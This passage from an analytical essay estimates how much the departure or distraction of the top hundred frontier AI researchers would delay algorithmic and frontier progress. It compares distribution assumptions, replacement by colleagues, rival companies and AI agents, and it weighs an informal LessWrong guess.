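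These delays apply only to algorithmic progress and assume that nobody else does the missing work. Dividing each delay by four gives an estimate of the delay to the frontier. One factor of two reflects the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute, which leaves half for algorithms, in the middle of the 36% to 59% range of other estimates. The other factor of two assumes that colleagues make up half of the lost work.

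| How contributions combine | Algorithmic progress lost if the best 100 leave | Delay if they lose a tenth of their time for a year | Delay to the frontier after both discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, added up | 2.9% | 1 day | a quarter of a day |
| 80/20 rule, added up | 53% | 19 days | 5 days |
| Lognormal, the best set the direction | 28% | 10 days | 2.5 days |

Even the largest of the final delays would be invisible from outside, since five days are worth only 0.2 points on Epoch AI's index.

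If the hundred left altogether, the same discounts would give delays of about 3, 48 and 25 days. A 25-day delay corresponds to one point on Epoch AI's index. Somebody might notice a difference of that size but could not trace it to its cause.

### How much colleagues can make good

The discount for colleagues is the weakest part of the calculation, because it shouldn't be the same in all three cases. In the lognormal case, the best hundred are worth an average of 3.1 median researchers each. If they left and their companies hired a hundred median researchers, the newcomers would make up about a third of the loss once they had settled in. Under the 80/20 rule, the best hundred are worth about 210 median researchers each, so the same newcomers would make up only about 0.5% of the loss.

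Hiring from outside the frontier companies would help even less. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at these companies has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. If the factor is three, new hires would make up only about a tenth of the loss in the lognormal case. In practice companies would also promote people and drop their least promising projects, so they could recover half of the loss in that case. Half is much too optimistic under the 80/20 rule if the differences between people come from skill.

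Differences in researchers' past output might come partly from opportunity. A researcher whose first project succeeds gets more chips and better colleagues for the second, and after a few rounds may have produced fifty times as much as someone equally good who was unlucky at the start. When the first researcher leaves, the chips and colleagues pass to someone else, who may do nearly as well. Departures could therefore cause only small losses even if past results follow an 80/20 distribution, which is another reason to distrust the 53% figure.

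If the best researchers set the direction, the second discount partly double-counts, because the 28% fall already assumes that deputies have taken over. Without it, losing a tenth of the hundred researchers' time would delay progress by 5 days instead of 2.5, and losing them altogether would delay it by 50 days instead of 25.

### Rival companies and AI agents

Rivals do little to shorten a delay of a few days. At the usual pace, a company one point behind the leader on Epoch AI's index is about 26 days behind, so if the leader slips by five days, it still leads and the frontier slips by five days too. Rivals limit the delay when the loss is large and falls mainly on one company. If all hundred researchers worked for the leader and it slowed down badly, a runner-up one point behind would take the lead, and the frontier would be delayed by at most about 26 days as long as the runner-up kept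 up its own pace.

When the hundred come from every leading company, only the companies further behind are unaffected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the American ones on Epoch AI's index, and suggests that the real gap is larger. If Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from, a mass departure from American companies could delay the frontier by at most about four months in a year. This limit doesn't change any of the delays in the table.

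AI agents could reduce the losses more. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the update, thinks AI already makes coding about twice as fast at the leading companies, and that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months. If that continued for a year, coding would go more than six times as fast as without AI, and a missing researcher's coding would be a small problem. But most of that improvement would have come anyway, so agents shorten the delay only when they take on work that would otherwise have waited for the missing person.

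It is much less certain that AI agents can do this for the choice of research direction. In tests on small problems with a clear score, the best agents choose experiments about as well as someone with 3.3 times the median taste. If that carried over to setting the direction of a whole field, progress would fall by only 11%, from 3.7 to 3.3, when the top hundred left. Nobody has tested this, and for now people still choose the problems.

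### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows how the delay varies when one assumption is changed at a time, starting from the lognormal case in which contributions add up. The last column gives the largest resulting delay divided by the smallest.

| Assumption | Range | Largest delay ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the distribution | Lognormal or 80/20 | 19 |
| Share of the loss that colleagues make good | None to nine tenths | 10 |
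| Whether the best set the direction | No or yes | 10 |
| Number of researchers in the field | 5,000 to 20,000 | 3.3 |
| Parallelization exponent | 0.3 to 1 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms' share of progress | 36% to 59% | 1.6 |
| Best researcher in a thousand, relative to the median | 3.7 to 4.35 | 1.1 |

The estimated delay depends most on the shape of the distribution, which supports Coelho's hunch that the important question is how unequal researchers' contributions are. But a better estimate of how good the best researcher in a thousand is would hardly change the result, because the forecasters' three values for it give almost the same delay. Those values don't show whether a few people beyond that point are hundreds of times better, or whether other people's work depends on them.

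The range for how much of the loss colleagues could make up is wide because the evidence is poor. The factor of ten depends partly on the upper limit of that range, and raising that limit to 99% would make the factor a hundred.

The calculation so far has used a parallelization exponent of 1, which means no penalty. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes an exponent of 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 technical staff, and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. For small losses, an exponent of 0.3 multiplies the delay by 0.3. This reduction overlaps with the discount for colleagues, since one reason for the penalty is that several people would have tried the same thing.

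The size of the field matters in the lognormal case because a hundred people are a larger part of a small field. They produce 5.2% of the output in a field of 5,000 and 1.6% in a field of 20,000. Under the 80/20 rule, their share falls only from 58% to 48%, so the exact number of frontier researchers matters little.

A frontier company could learn something about the distribution from its own records by counting the people who proposed the changes in its latest model and measuring how much each change improved the model. If one in a hundred of its researchers had proposed half of the improvement, that would favour the 80/20 rule. The company still wouldn't know how soon somebody else would have proposed the same changes.

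### How many departures would halve progress

Coelho starts from a given slowdown and asks how many people would have to leave to cause it. The next table gives that number, assuming that the best researchers leave and that nobody replaces their work, except where deputies take over the choice of direction.

| How contributions combine | To halve algorithmic progress | To halve frontier progress, if algorithms supply 59% of it |
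|---|---|---|
| 80/20 rule, added up | 67 | 3,100 |
| Lognormal, the best set the direction | 730 | 9,200 |
| Lognormal, added up | 3,400 | 7,300 |

The numbers in the last column are so large because compute would continue to improve the models. If algorithms supply 59% of frontier progress, algorithmic progress has to fall by about 85% to halve it. If algorithms supply exactly half, as in the discounts above, algorithmic progress has to stop completely, and all 10,000 people would have to leave. If they supply less than half, frontier progress would not halve even if everyone left.

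This can't be literally true, because a company that had lost most of its technical staff would struggle to finish a large training run, let alone one five times the size of the last. The contribution from compute would therefore start to fall well before departures reached that scale. If it fell exactly as fast as algorithmic progress, the middle column would give the answer. The true number lies between the middle and last columns, probably closer to the last for a departure of a few hundred people, because enough of their colleagues would remain to run the clusters.

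Changing the algorithmic share from 36% to 59% made little difference to the delay from distraction, multiplying it by 1.6. Here, whether an answer exists at all can depend on the share. The 9,200 in the table is also less reliable than the other figures, because it assumes that 800 people with a good leader could do as much as 10,000. Accounting for the lost labour would reduce it considerably.

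An informal guess posted on LessWrong is much lower. Its author, who admitted to having no relevant knowledge and being poorly calibrated, was 75% confident that *n* was between 25 and 1,000, and thought it was most likely below 250. The author started with staff of 4,500 at OpenAI, 2,500 at Anthropic and 6,000 at Google DeepMind, roughly doubled each number to allow for growth, and treated all 25,000 people as researchers. The top 1% would then be 250 people, and the author supposed that losing 100 of them would roughly halve progress. Replacements would reduce the slowdown, while the exceptional talent of the very best researchers would increase it.

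After reading that about 50 senior people had left OpenAI, the author raised the lower limit to 100. The author thought it plausible that those departures had at least halved OpenAI's speed, and also that the estimate had not properly allowed for there being several companies. OpenAI's releases since 2024 don't show a slowdown of that size, although much of the work behind them began before the departures.

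The guess is close to what the 80/20 rule implies. Under that rule, the best 100 people in a field of 25,000 would produce 47% of the output, and the best 170 would produce half. In the lognormal case, the best 8,400 would produce half if contributions add up, and about 1,800 would have to leave to halve algorithmic progress if the best set the direction. Both numbers are above the guess's upper limit of 1,000.

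The guess also leaves out compute. Removing a hundred people would halve frontier progress only if they produced nearly all algorithmic progress or their absence also disrupted the training runs, and if their replacements were almost useless for a year. Any one of these conditions could hold for a particular project at a particular company, but it seems very unlikely that all of them would hold at every frontier company at once. A hundred departures would more plausibly delay frontier progress by three and a half to seven weeks. That range assumes that the best researchers set the direction and that their colleagues make up between none and half of the remaining loss.
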